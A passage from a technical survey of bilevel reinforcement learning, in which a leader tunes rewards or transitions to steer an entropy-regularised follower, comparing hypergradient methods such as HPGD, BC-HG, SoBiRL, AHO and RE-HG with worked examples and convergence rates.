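At the optimum, the bracket is zero for every action. Changing the policy in another state alters d(s), but d(s) multiplies the bracket, so the product stays zero. By the envelope theorem, the change also has no first-order effect on Q^π or V^π. The Hessian's entries linking different states are therefore zero. Its block for state s is −λ d(s) C(s), where C(s) is the matrix that converts small changes in the logits into changes in the probabilities.

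The cross-derivative for the same state is d(s) π(a | s) [∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s)]. Setting the total derivative of the gradient to zero gives:

λ d(s) C(s) ∇θ(s) = d(s) π(· | s) [ ∇Q(s, ·) − ∇V(s) ]

The product C(s) ∇θ(s) is the change in the probabilities, ∇π. Dividing both sides by λ d(s) gives the softmax derivative. The leader never has to invert C(s), so it doesn't matter that the redundant logits make the Hessian singular.

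In the two-state example with the log-odds of going as the only policy parameter, the Hessian is −1.82 · 0.25 = −0.455 and the cross-derivative is 0.744. Dividing the cross-derivative by the Hessian and changing the sign gives 1.64, and multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.25 again gives 0.41.

The closed form also covers states the follower never visits. At these states d(s) is zero, which makes the Hessian singular, but the softmax derivative still describes how the follower would act if it reached them. The closed form also requires solving a smaller linear system. With 20 states and 5 actions, I − γP^π has 400 entries, while the Hessian of a policy with one logit per state-action pair has 10,000.

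### What the closed form assumes

The closed form holds only if the follower is optimal for an entropy-regularised objective and its policy class can represent the softmax. A small network that can only approximate the softmax has a different best response, so the general implicit formula applies instead. The closed form gives the change in the action probabilities, not in the network's weights, which is enough if the leader's objective depends only on the follower's behaviour.

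Unfinished training causes smaller errors in the closed form than in the Hessian formula. When the follower in the bonus example stopped early, the Hessian formula gave a response of −5.2 instead of 2. The closed form gives 1/λ = 2 there for any current policy, because it already incorporates the optimality condition. With several states, the closed form depends on the current policy through P^π, so errors remain. If training had stopped at p = 0.3 in the two-state example, the closed form would give 0.51 instead of 0.41, which still has the right sign.

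The formula is more sensitive to how the follower plans. In the two-state example, a follower that applies a softmax to ordinary Q-values, like Neu and Szepesvári's, would go 65% of the time, and its response to x would be 0.20, half as large. For a given policy, the computed response is also proportional to 1/λ, so a leader who takes the temperature λ to be half its true value will overestimate the response by a factor of two.

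Computing ∇V exactly also requires the transition probabilities for every state and action. Without them, the leader can estimate the expected sums from trajectories, as the next section explains.

### Adaptive Model Design

Chen and colleagues compute the derivatives alongside the follower's values. Each step of their inner loop updates the soft Q-function and then its derivative, using the current softmax policy in place of the optimal one. The designer takes a gradient step in x after K of these updates.

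The derivative converges more slowly than the values do. An error in the Q-values makes the policy slightly wrong, so it averages the derivatives with the wrong weights. After K inner updates, the error bound has one term that shrinks like γ^K and another that shrinks like Kγ^K. With γ = 0.9, γ^K falls below 0.01 after 44 updates, but Kγ^K takes 86. Lower temperatures enlarge the slower term, because the same error in the Q-values changes the policy more. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting at a high temperature, where fewer inner updates are enough, and lowering it as the design improves.

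Thoma and colleagues object that this method requires too much of the follower, who has to solve its problem by soft value iteration and give the leader access to the computation. These requirements are reasonable when the follower is a simulation on the leader's own computer, but a household responding to taxes would not cooperate in this way. They also note that the convergence guarantee assumes F is convex in x when the leader minimises it, which the softmax formula does not ensure.

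### M-SoBiRL and its warm starts

Solving the follower's problem to high accuracy after every change in x wastes computation, because a small change in x barely affects the solution. Yang and colleagues' M-SoBiRL (model-based soft bilevel reinforcement learning) therefore carries its estimates over from one leader step to the next.

It uses the adjoint method to avoid computing ∇V for each reward parameter. Let c(s, a) = π(a | s) ∂f/∂π(a | s) be the leader's sensitivity to each action, weighted by its probability. The response term is then:

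(1/λ) [ Σ_s,a c(s, a) ∇r(s, a) − Σ_s w(s) m(s) ]

Here w solves (I − γP^π)ᵀ w = b, where b(s) is the sum of c(s, a) over actions a, minus γ times the sum of P(s | s′, a′) c(s′, a′) over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). However many reward parameters there are, w has one entry per state. By contrast, Ma and colleagues evaluate the policy once for every state-action pair that carries a payment, and they advise leaders to limit how many pairs carry payments.

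Yang and colleagues write the leader's problem as minimising a loss. Each round of M-SoBiRL has four steps:

1. Use the current policy to form the linear system for w. Improve the previous w by one gradient step on the squared error of that system.
2. Compute the approximate hypergradient from w and the current Q-values, and take one step in x.
3. Apply the soft Bellman update N times for the new reward, starting from the previous Q-values.
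4. Take the softmax of the new Q-values as the next policy.

In the two-state example, raising x by 0.01 puts the old Q-values off by at most 0.1, and each Bellman update removes at least a tenth of the largest error. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 44 updates starting from the old Q-values and 85 starting from zero. M-SoBiRL runs a fixed number of updates, N, per round, whatever accuracy they reach. If x kept rising by 0.01 per round, the largest error would settle at 0.9 with N = 1 and at 0.054 with N = 10. The errors shrink as the leader nears a stationary point because its steps get smaller.

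N can therefore stay constant, whereas A-PARL gives the follower one more policy step at every reward update. Yang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed N and suitable step sizes, the average squared hypergradient over K rounds falls in proportion to 1/K. The proof requires bounded rewards with bounded, smoothly varying derivatives, and similar regularity of the leader's objective.

The appendix bounds the spectral norm of the inverse of I − γP^π, the largest factor by which the inverse can lengthen a vector, by 1/(1 − γ), which is too small. In the two-state example this bound is 10, but the true norm is 13.0. Multiplying the bound by the square root of the number of states corrects it. The guaranteed progress per step then shrinks as the number of states grows, but the rate in K should stay the same.

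The update for w also converges more slowly than necessary, because using gradient steps on the squared error squares the condition number of the system. In the two-state example, with a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue, each step removes about 1.2% of the error in the slowest direction. Repeatedly replacing w with b + γ(P^π)ᵀ w would remove 10% per step with a similar amount of computation.

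A small error in w can cause a large error in the response term. For the leader who gains 10 per step in B, if the sensitivities are computed from the leader's own Q-values, the response term of 11.33 is the difference between about 761 and 750, and a 1% error in w would change it by 7.5. To avoid this, the leader can subtract from each ∂f/∂π(a | s) its probability-weighted average over the actions in s. The exact answer stays the same because the probabilities in each state sum to one, but the entries of w shrink to about 11, so a 1% error changes the response term by only 0.11.

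Yang and colleagues tested M-SoBiRL on one synthetic problem, where it converged. Because the algorithm updates every state and action in every round, they used a sampled version with neural networks for Atari games and simulated robots.

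## Estimating the gradient from the follower's behaviour

Many leaders do not know the transition probabilities. They only see what the follower does and cannot influence how it learns. A tax authority, for example, observes how much households work and spend but has no access to their planning. Such a leader has to estimate, from the follower's trajectories, the expected discounted sums of reward derivatives that appear in the closed form.

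Suppose the leader's objective is a discounted sum of its own rewards along the follower's path. Let Q_L(s, a) be the leader's expected discounted reward after the follower takes action a in state s. The response term is then:

(1/λ) E[ Σ_t γ^t Q_L(s_t, a_t) ( ∇Q(s_t, a_t) − ∇V(s_t) ) ]

Q and V are still the follower's soft values, and ∇V(s) is the average of ∇Q(s, a) over the follower's actions. The leader can learn Q_L from its own rewards with standard methods. The bracketed term is difficult to estimate because it compares what happens after one action with what happens on average from the same state.

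### Rollouts of random length

Thoma and colleagues built HPGD (hyper policy gradient descent), the first method with a convergence proof for this setting. At each step, the follower trains on the current reward by any method. The leader then draws a state from a distribution that covers all states, draws an action from the follower's policy, and estimates ∇Q − ∇V for that pair from fresh trajectories of the trained follower (rollouts). The leader multiplies this estimate by the sensitivity of its objective to that action's probability, then divides by λ and by the probability of drawing that state. Adding the direct term gives an estimate of the hypergradient.

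The discounted sum of ∇r has infinitely many terms, but a rollout has to stop. HPGD continues each rollout with probability γ after every step, so its length follows a geometric distribution. The rollout is still running after t steps with probability γ^t, so the undiscounted sum of ∇r over its steps equals the discounted sum on average, with no truncation bias. With γ = 0.9, a rollout takes ten steps on average.

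Gradient estimates from rollouts are noisy. In the two-state example, in rollouts that start by going to B, the number of steps spent there averages 9, with a standard deviation of 9.5. In rollouts from A that start with the follower's own choice, it averages 8.18 and varies about as much. The leader needs to estimate the difference, 0.82. With independent rollouts, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that difference would take about 27,000 pairs. If both rollouts in a pair have the same random length, much of the noise cancels and about 220 pairs are enough.

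The follower need not be exactly optimal. Thoma and colleagues assume only that its policy is close to the best response on average, and show that the bias of the gradient estimate is at most proportional to the distance between the two. Soft value iteration, soft Q-learning and natural policy gradient can all produce a policy that close.

Choosing where the rollouts start is a stronger requirement. A designer with a simulator can place a robot in any position and dictate its first move, but a tax authority cannot set a household's wealth, watch what it does, and then return it to the same position to see what follows from a different choice.

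### Stopping the follower's training at random

Thoma and colleagues show that a leader that controls the follower's training, for instance because the follower is a simulated agent, can avoid most of the training steps. Suppose the follower uses soft Q-learning, which learns soft Q-values from sampled transitions. Reducing the bias of the hypergradient to the order of 2^(−K/2), where K sets the accuracy, takes on the order of K·2^K learning steps. Their alternative, randomly truncated soft Q-learning, has the same bias but takes only about K² steps on average.

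It uses checkpoints during training, with checkpoint k after about k·2^k steps. Let G_k be the hypergradient estimate from the policy at checkpoint k. The estimate after full training is the first one plus all the later corrections:

G_K = G₁ + (G₂ − G₁) + (G₃ − G₂) + … + (G_K − G_{K−1})

The leader computes only one of these corrections. It picks k at random with a probability p_k proportional to 2^(−k), trains the follower as far as checkpoint k + 1, and uses:

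G₁ + (G_{k+1} − G_k) / p_k

Dividing by p_k compensates for the skipped corrections, so the estimate still has the same average as G_K. If checkpoint k comes after k·2^k steps, full training takes 10,240 steps for K = 10. With random truncation, about half of the runs stop after 8 steps, and the average run takes about 108. One run in 511 takes all 10,240 steps, and the leader multiplies that run's correction by 511.

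With such large weights, the estimate is useful only if the corrections shrink as quickly as the weights grow. Two nearly identical policies give nearly identical gradients on average, but separate rollouts would still differ by chance. Thoma and colleagues therefore average over several rollouts and use the same sampled action for both checkpoints, reweighting to correct for the difference between the two policies. The variance then grows only in proportion to K.

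### Centring the leader's value

Kudo and colleagues remove the need for chosen starting points with a short piece of algebra. In a given state, the response term averages the leader's value Q_L times the follower's gradient ∇Q, after subtracting from ∇Q its own average over actions. This is the covariance of the two quantities. A covariance stays the same whichever of the two is centred, so the leader can subtract the average from its own value instead:

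E[ Q_L(s, a) ( ∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s) ) ] = E[ ( Q_L(s, a) − V_L(s) ) ∇Q(s, a) ]

V_L(s) is the average of Q_L(s, a) over the follower's actions. Kudo and colleagues call the difference Q_L − V_L the leader's benefit from the action, and they call the rearrangement the Boltzmann covariance trick. Their algorithm, BC-HG, estimates ∇Q(s, a) from what happened after the follower took action a in state s. The leader doesn't need to know what would have happened after a different action, because it can compare actions using a single learned function, Q_L.

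One leader in the two-state example gains 10 for every step in B and pays the follower x = ln 2 of it. In state A, this leader's value is 83.8 if the follower goes and 68.5 if it stays. The average is 76.1, so the benefit is 7.6 for going and −7.6 for staying. Multiplying each benefit by the follower's gradient for the same action, 9 for going and 7.36 for staying, and averaging the products gives 6.23. Centring the follower's gradients first gives the same number. Multiplying 6.23 by the 1.82 discounted steps in A gives the response term of 11.33 found earlier.

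Another advantage is that the benefit is one number, while ∇V has an entry for each parameter in x. In a continuous state space, where no state recurs exactly, HPGD has to train a network to predict this vector. BC-HG only adds up reward gradients along recorded paths.

The two forms have the same average but different amounts of noise. In the example, each visit to A contributes the benefit times the discounted sum of ∇r along the path that followed. This product has a mean of 6.23 and a standard deviation of 62, mostly because a sum of around 8 is multiplied by ±7.6. Also subtracting 8.18 from the sum, a step BC-HG omits, would reduce the standard deviation to 5 and the number of visits needed for 10% accuracy from about 10,000 to about 70. The subtracted value can be rough, because the benefits average to zero in every state, so any error that does not depend on the action cancels.

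### Weak entropy and many parameters

Kudo and colleagues compared the two methods on a grid of 104 cells. The follower walks to a goal, and the leader earns 1 whenever the follower passes through a target cell. To steer the follower there, the leader can place penalties on cells, which reduces its own payoff. It distributes a total penalty of 0.2 using 105 parameters, one of which holds penalty that has no effect. Each leader step used 100 recorded trajectories, and the temperature was 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005.

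At the lowest temperature, an action worth 0.01 less than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely, so the follower almost always takes the same action in a given cell. As a result, the version of HPGD that uses only recorded trajectories stops working. It estimates ∇Q(s, a) from the visits to s in which the follower took action a, and ∇V(s) from all visits to s. If the follower took the same action every time, the two averages are identical and the estimated response is zero. The leader's estimated gradient then includes only what the penalties subtract from its objective, so the leader removes them.

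In the experiments, the HPGD variants got stuck with no penalties and no reward at a temperature of 0.001, as did a leader who ignored the response term. BC-HG did better at all three temperatures, averaged over ten runs. It also did better than a variant of HPGD that learned Q_L in the same way, so the gain came from the rearrangement. Another variant received 10,000 extra trajectories per step from random starting cells, and it did not deteriorate in the same way when entropy weakened.

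However, the task suits BC-HG. In Thoma and colleagues' original version, the follower had one of two randomly chosen goals, so it took different actions in the same cell. Kudo and colleagues removed one goal because this variety hid the weakness they wanted to show. HPGD may therefore work well enough with a varied population of followers.

Kudo and colleagues also tested a continuous problem in which the follower heats and cools a four-zone building and the leader sets eight insulation and airflow parameters. BC-HG reached a return of about −200; random settings mostly give between −600 and −150. HPGD improved more slowly or got worse. At the highest learning rate, it mainly saved on insulation and airflow and failed to keep the temperatures stable. Kudo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning an eight-entry gradient. Eight entries is still few, so the results provide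 little evidence about reward networks with thousands of weights.

The method also extends to leaders who act in the environment themselves. In a game with three states, the leader earns 1 each time the follower enters state A. The leader then either lets the follower continue to a reward of 2 or sends it back with a loss of 1. Sending the follower back returns it to A sooner, but a follower who is sent back too often stops entering A. If we ignore discounting, the follower breaks even when the leader lets it continue 40% of the time.

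Leaders that ignored the response term ended up letting the follower through about 40% of the time, and at that rate the follower chose A only 47% of the time. Leaders trained with BC-HG let the follower through 53% of the time, and the follower nearly always chose A. Given these probabilities, the leader earns about 0.40 per step with BC-HG and 0.21 without the response term.

### Keeping only the immediate derivative

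Yang and colleagues' model-free algorithm, SoBiRL, avoids revisits in a cruder way. As Kudo and colleagues describe it, SoBiRL replaces ∇Q(s, a) with its first term, ∇r(s, a), and ∇V(s) with the average of ∇r(s, a) over the follower's actions. The leader can compute both replacements from the reward function and the follower's policy, without following the trajectory further.

The truncation is exact when the follower makes a single decision, as in the bonus example, but fails when the reward comes later than the choice. In the two-state example, no reward in A depends on x, so SoBiRL's estimate of the response there is zero instead of 0.41. The truncation also cannot handle a leader who changes the transition probabilities, because the effect of those changes only appears from the next step onwards.

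The truncation explains why SoBiRL got stuck without penalties on the grid too. The penalties there depend on the cell, not the action, so ∇r(s, a) is the same for every action and equals its average over actions. The truncated response term is therefore exactly zero, and SoBiRL ends up ignoring the follower's response.

Yang and colleagues designed SoBiRL for learning rewards from human feedback and tested it on Atari games. A reward network can score each action directly there, so part of the follower's response shows up in the immediate reward. How much the truncation matters depends on how far ahead the agent has to plan to obtain the rewards it is learning.

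### Policy networks that cannot represent the softmax

The closed form is not exact for a policy network that can only approximate the softmax. Saxena and colleagues adapt the closed form to this case with an algorithm called AHO (approximate hypergradient optimisation).

AHO trains the network by policy gradient and estimates the Q-values of the resulting policy. The softmax of these Q-values is a second policy, which the network can only approximate. AHO defines W(s, a) as the expected discounted sum of ∇r if the follower took action a in state s and followed the softmax policy from then on, and U(s) as the average of W(s, a) under the softmax policy. A learning rule similar to Q-learning can estimate both, with ∇r in place of the reward. In the hypergradient, AHO replaces the derivative of the network's log-probabilities with W − U divided by the temperature.

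The exact derivatives of the values would be harder to compute. The network's soft value is lower than the softmax policy's by λ times the KL divergence between the two policies. Differentiating the network's value brings in the derivative of this divergence in every state, so the simple recursion no longer holds. W and U omit the derivative of the divergence.

Saxena and colleagues bound the resulting error using two measures of how well the network fits: the average gap between the two policies' log-probabilities, and the average gap between the derivatives of those log-probabilities with respect to x. If the network can represent the softmax for every reward, both gaps are zero and the hypergradient is exact.

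The condition on the derivatives is hard to meet, because a network can match the softmax perfectly at one reward and still respond differently when the reward changes. Suppose a follower faces two equally common situations, each with a choice between working and resting, and its network always gives the same output in both. If the net reward for working is zero in both situations, the softmax and the network both give working a probability of one half. Then the leader raises the bonus for working in only one situation. With λ = 0.5, the softmax probability of working rises at a rate of 0.5 in that situation and does not change in the other. The network's probability has to be the same in both, so it rises at a rate of 0.25 in each.

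Because AHO would use the softmax's response, a leader who cares only about work in the situation with the higher bonus would overestimate the bonus's effect by a factor of two, and a leader who cares only about the other situation would miss the effect entirely. The implicit formula with the Hessian would give the correct effect in both situations, because it differentiates the network's own optimum. AHO is therefore a good approximation for flexible networks, but it does not fully replace the Hessian for rigid ones.

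### What the leader must know about the follower

BC-HG does not interfere with the follower's training, but Kudo and colleagues assume that the leader can see the resulting policy and value function. The value function appears in ∇Q only in the extra term for changing transitions.

If the leader only adds a bonus to the follower's own reward, that term and the derivative of the follower's own reward are both zero. This leaves the derivative of the bonus, which the leader knows, summed along paths that the leader can observe. The benefit Q_L − V_L depends only on the leader's rewards and the follower's behaviour.

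The leader can therefore improve an added bonus without learning the follower's true reward, although Kusaka and colleagues list that reward as a requirement of HPGD, SoBiRL and BC-HG. The formulas do require it if x changes the weight on part of the follower's existing reward, because the derivative then contains that part.

The temperature does matter, because the whole response term is proportional to 1/λ. In the bonus example, suppose one follower has a cost of effort of 1 and a temperature of 0.5, and a second has a cost of 1.8 and a temperature of 0.1. At a bonus of 2, both work 88% of the time, so we cannot distinguish them at that bonus, however many observations we make. But the first follower's chance of working rises at a rate of 0.21 per unit of bonus, and the second's at 1.05.

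The leader can find a follower's temperature by changing the bonus. At a bonus of 2.1, the two followers work 90% and 95% of the time, so their log-odds of working have risen by 0.2 and 1. Dividing the change in the bonus by these increases gives the two temperatures. With several states, the leader can compare the observed changes in log-probabilities with the changes in ∇Q − ∇V that it predicts from the paths. Gradient ascent changes x at every step, so the leader collects the necessary data as it learns.

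The leader must also know the follower's discount factor. In the two-state example, a leader who watches the follower but assumes a factor of 0.8 when the true value is 0.9 would compute a response of 0.33 instead of 0.41.

### Hidden rewards when the dynamics change

A leader who changes the transitions needs the follower's values. If the follower's reward is hidden, the leader has to infer it by inverse reinforcement learning. Kusaka and colleagues' RE-HG (reward-estimated hypergradient) method combines this inference with BC-HG.

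The obstacle is potential-based shaping, which changes the follower's values but not its policy, so behaviour under one set of transitions cannot reveal it.

Using the shaped value V − Φ instead of V adds an error of −E[Σ_t γ^(t+1) Φ(s_{t+1}) ∇log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)] to ∇Q(s, a). In the two-state example, the response to the success probability q was zero, but shaping with Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 0 changed the computed response to 0.041. With Φ(A) = 10 it would be 0.41, and with Φ(A) = −10 it would be −0.41. All three rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so the error can have any size and either sign.

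Observing the follower under other transitions removes the ambiguity. The shaping term, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), depends on the transitions, so a reward that produces the same behaviour as the true one under one set of transitions generally won't under another. If the leader lowers q to 0.5 in the example, the actual follower still goes half the time, but a follower with the shaped reward for Φ(A) = 1 would go 46% of the time. About 800 observed decisions in A would separate these rates by two standard errors.

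A leader who is improving the transitions by gradient steps produces such variation without trying. Kusaka and colleagues use it as follows. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = ω · φ(s, a), with unknown weights ω. For each setting k of the transitions, inverse reinforcement learning gives an estimate ω_k. They also compute a matrix M_k, which measures how much the expected discounted features vary between the follower's actions. A change in ω along a direction with no such variation leaves the behaviour unchanged, so ω_k says nothing about that direction. The combined estimate solves:

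(M₁ + M₂ + … + M_K) ω = M₁ω₁ + M₂ω₂ + … + M_Kω_K

Each M_k gives no weight to the part of ω_k that the behaviour cannot determine, so any error left in the combined estimate must be undetectable from the behaviour under every setting of the transitions. If the settings vary enough, the only such error is a constant added to all rewards, which does not affect the hypergradient.

With limited data, chance makes the undetermined directions look slightly informative. RE-HG therefore sets the small eigenvalues of each M_k to zero and the others to one before summing the matrices. It then computes how a follower with the estimated reward would behave, and estimates the hypergradient from simulated trajectories of this substitute follower. Because the substitute is available for any state and action, Kusaka and colleagues can also subtract ∇V from ∇Q to reduce noise, a step that BC-HG omits.

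When x affects only the transitions, the method does not need the temperature λ separately, because the follower's response depends on its values divided by λ, and Kusaka and colleagues estimate the reward in those units from the start. A bonus in known units cannot be rescaled this way, so the temperature matters there.

Their main convergence result assumes that the settings of the transitions are fixed in advance and that the estimates are independent. Neither assumption holds when each estimate influences the leader's next step. A second result allows for this influence, but it covers a variant that computes M_k from earlier or separate data, not the algorithm they ran. The leader's steps could also become too similar to provide new information. In three runs of 400 steps, the condition number of the combined matrix stayed between 7 and 103, so the steps varied enough in that task.

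### How well the inferred rewards work

Kusaka and colleagues compared RE-HG with an oracle given the follower's true reward and the transitions. In a small game similar to the three-state one above, RE-HG performed about as well as the oracle, and both did much better than a leader who ignored the follower's response. The estimated rewards correlated only weakly with the true ones, mostly because of errors in situations the follower rarely reached, but the direction of the hypergradient was still close to the oracle's. An existing method that estimates one reward from all past observations had a similar return, 21.5 against 20.8 for RE-HG, but it requires known transitions.

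A harder test used a building with eight zones and 16 leader parameters. The follower cared most about a zone without a heating or cooling unit, which it could influence only through the neighbouring zones. Here, RE-HG clearly beat the oracle:

| Method | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| RE-HG | −129.6 |
| Ignoring the response | −153.2 |
| Oracle with the response term scaled down, best result | −154.2 |
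| Oracle with the gradient's length fixed, best result | −171.1 |
| Oracle with other learning rates, best result | −170.5 |

Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to the size of the oracle's response term, not to RE-HG estimating the gradient more accurately. In their account, the follower's strong preference for one zone made that term so large that it outweighed the others, leaving the leader in a poor local optimum. Removing small eigenvalues limits the size of the estimated reward and so keeps the terms in balance. The oracle improved when they reduced the follower's preference for that zone, which is consistent with their explanation.

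The oracle may also have followed a wrong gradient. For this task, the implementation subtracts an expected future value from the leader's value to reduce noise, but according to the appendix, this biases the estimate. If the oracle used the same correction, its failure is weaker evidence about exact hypergradients. Either way, the result is a reason not to judge a gradient estimator by the final return alone.

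Inferring the reward only once, at the start, did much worse than RE-HG. Without later observations to correct it, the estimate was so steep that the gradient's norm reached about ten million, compared with about ten for RE-HG.

RE-HG also worked with followers that were not optimal. When the follower reacted to temperature deviations 35% less strongly than it should have, RE-HG reached −99.7 and the oracle about −152. The oracle used the right reward but predicted an optimal response to it. RE-HG used the reward that best explained the follower's actual behaviour, which partly accounted for its mistakes. This helps the leader as long as the mistakes stay the same when the transitions change.

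RE-HG still requires a list of features that can express the follower's reward, and either the transition probabilities or a simulator in which to run the substitute follower. In the building task, the return stayed between −128.4 and −129.5 even when the true reward contained products of temperatures in different zones and the features did not. The method may be less robust with human followers, because the leader would have to guess which features matter to them.

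## Cost, convergence and where the gradient fails

A leader who can estimate the hypergradient still needs to know how many steps and samples it takes to find a good reward. Convergence theorems provide a partial answer by bounding how many are needed to make the hypergradient small, but they assume conditions that many followers do not meet.

### Rates on one scale

Some papers bound the length of the hypergradient and others bound its squared length. A length of at most δ means a squared length of at most ε = δ², so 1/δ⁴ steps is the same as 1/ε² steps. The table uses the squared length and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A leader step is one change to the reward.

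| Method | What the leader uses | Main conditions | Leader steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PARL | Exact gradients, Hessian and cross-derivative | PL condition, unique optimum, Hessian eigenvalues away from zero | 1/ε | None given |
| Shen and colleagues' penalty method | First derivatives and a nearly optimal follower | Finite MDP | w/ε for penalty weight w | None given |
| HPGD | Follower's trajectories | Finite MDP, entropy bonus | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
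| HPGD with random stopping | Trajectories and control of training | Finite MDP, entropy bonus | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| SoBiRL | Exact expectations | Finite MDP, entropy bonus | 1/ε | None given |
| Stoc-SoBiRL | Sampled trajectories | Finite MDP, entropy bonus | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | Trajectories of two followers | PL condition on a mixture of both objectives | 1/ε | 1/ε³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed temperature | Sampled transitions | Finite MDP, entropy bonus, invertible Hessian | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
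| Zeng and colleagues, falling temperature | Sampled transitions | As above, down to zero temperature | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1/ε¹⁰ |
| AHO | Sampled trajectories | PL condition, isolated optimum, flexible policy network | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | Trajectories shared by two followers | Finite actions, strong KL penalty, conditions on the starting policy | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

Several of these figures differ between papers. Yang and colleagues give the penalty method's rate as w/ε and note that w must be at least of order 1/√ε, which makes the rate 1/ε^1.5 or slower, while Saxena and colleagues list it as 1/ε. Stoc-SoBiRL, a stochastic algorithm with momentum, appears in the 2025 conference version of Yang and colleagues' paper. The proofs for SoBiRL in that work cover an estimator that sums reward derivatives along whole trajectories, so they do not apply to the truncated version that Kudo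 and colleagues describe. Chakraborty and colleagues call their rate a sample complexity, but it counts leader steps with exact derivatives.

HPGD's total sample count is 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε³, depending on how the proof bounds the bias in the hypergradient. Thoma and colleagues bound the average squared hypergradient by a constant times 1/(αT) + δ + α, where α is the leader's step size, T is the number of leader steps and δ here measures the follower's distance from its best response. All three terms are of order ε if α and δ are of order ε and T is of order 1/ε². Soft Q-learning needs about 1/δ² samples per leader step to get that close, so the total is 1/ε⁴, the figure that Zeng and colleagues list. But the proof multiplies the bias by the hypergradient, and the product of two quantities is at most half the sum of their squares. This inequality replaces δ with δ² in the bound, so a follower error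 of √ε is enough and the total falls to 1/ε³. The table in Thoma and colleagues' paper also implies 1/ε³ after conversion.

One reported improvement comes from mixing two scales, the gradient's length and its square. Gaur and colleagues (2025) say that their analysis also cuts the samples needed for ordinary bilevel problems from 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε³. The 1/ε⁶ figure comes from *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2024) and refers to the gradient's length. On the squared scale it is also 1/ε³, as Zeng and colleagues report it. Gaur and colleagues' introduction gives their own rate as 1/ε⁴ in one place, but their theorem gives 1/ε³.

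The exponent 3 comes from the trade-off between bias and noise in comparing two nearby followers. Keeping the squared bias near ε requires σ² to be about ε, and each leader step then needs about 1/ε² samples to reduce the noise to ε. With 1/ε leader steps, the total is 1/ε³. AHO doesn't divide by σ, so it needs only 1/ε samples per step and 1/ε² in total. The 2026 method shares trajectories between the followers, which keeps the variance bounded as σ shrinks. It takes 1/ε² small steps with a roughly constant number of samples in each, so its total is also about 1/ε².

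Gaur and colleagues tested this prediction on a small problem with continuous states and two actions. Over ten seeds, the average squared hypergradient fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as predicted, even when the value estimates started out wrong. They cite a lower bound by Ji (2026) for bilevel problems with a strongly convex follower, which is 1/ε² on this scale. Matching this bound does not prove their method optimal, because the problem class and the sampling model differ. HPGD with random stopping already had the same exponent in 2024, for finite MDPs and a leader who controls the follower's training.

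Most of these methods also need the target accuracy in advance, because it determines the batch sizes and the length of the follower's training. Running them longer than planned does not improve the guarantee. Zeng and colleagues update the reward, the policy and the value estimates together with shrinking step sizes, so their bound keeps falling for as long as the algorithm runs.

### What a small hypergradient means

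The theorems concern stationary points, where the hypergradient is close to zero. Such a point may be a good reward, but it may also be a poor local maximum, a minimum or a point on a plateau. In the bonus example at a temperature of 0.01, a leader who starts at a bonus of 0.5 is on a plateau, where the hypergradient is already small enough to meet any realistic convergence target before the first step.

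How strict a given ε is also depends on the units. If the leader measures the bonus in cents instead of dollars, every slope is a hundred times smaller and its square ten thousand times smaller, so the same ε can be hard to meet in one problem and easy in another.

Most of the bounds are on an average over all the leader's steps, so they apply to a reward picked at random from the run, which is what HPGD returns. AHO's pseudocode returns the last reward, where a bound on the average does not guarantee a small hypergradient.

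### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

As a formula, the PL condition requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every θ:

½ ‖J_θ(x, θ)‖² ≥ μ [ max J − J(x, θ) ]

If J also has curvature bounded by L, each gradient step of size 1/L multiplies the follower's shortfall by at most 1 − μ/L. The follower can then reach an error of ε in about log(1/ε) steps, so its training adds only a logarithmic factor to many of the rates.

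Papers assume the condition for different functions. Chakraborty and colleagues assume it for the follower's objective J, together with a unique optimum. In their 2025 paper, Gaur and colleagues assume it for J + σf, the mixture that the second follower maximises, at every small σ. Saxena and colleagues sometimes describe this as a condition on the leader's objective, while Gaur and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, describe it as a condition on the follower's objective. AHO needs it only for J. Neither Thoma and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues need it, because they differentiate the soft Bellman equations.

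Even with an entropy bonus, no single μ satisfies the condition at all of a softmax follower's logits. In the bonus example with x = 2, c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the optimal logit is 2. At a logit of 0, the condition holds for any μ up to 0.14. At −5 the limit is 0.00026, and at −10 it is 0.000000035. A follower that almost never works has a tiny gradient, because changing its logit barely changes its behaviour, but its shortfall is close to the maximum.

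As Yang and colleagues point out, earlier work had established only a non-uniform version of the condition, in which μ depends on the current policy. This version is enough if training never makes any action too unlikely, but a proof has to show that it never does. The gradient can also vanish at a suboptimal policy, as it does in Gaur and colleagues' 2026 counterexample.

Their own proof works in a small region around a reference policy. They assume that changing any policy parameter there has a distinct effect on behaviour, and they make the KL penalty strong enough to outweigh any upward curvature from the reward. The follower's objective then has a single peak in the region. After each update, the algorithm checks that both followers are still well inside the region and returns the initial reward if either is not. This happens with probability at most ε.

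In the proof, the follower's best response always lies within a quarter of the region's radius from the reference policy, so the theorem does not cover cases where the leader needs the follower to behave very differently from the way it started.

### Follower error, temperature and horizon

If the follower is only nearly optimal, the resulting bias in the hypergradient is at most proportional to the follower's error, but the constant can be large at low temperatures. Suppose the leader has found the best bonus, where the true hypergradient is zero, and the follower works half a percentage point more often than it should. At a temperature of 0.5, the closed form then gives about −0.01. At 0.01, the same error means that the follower always works instead of 99.5% of the time, so the response term vanishes and the closed form gives −1.

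The general bound on the response comes from the softmax derivative. If no reward derivative exceeds K in size, the discounted sums ∇Q and ∇V are each at most K/(1 − γ). The derivative of any action's probability is therefore at most:

2K / (λ(1 − γ))

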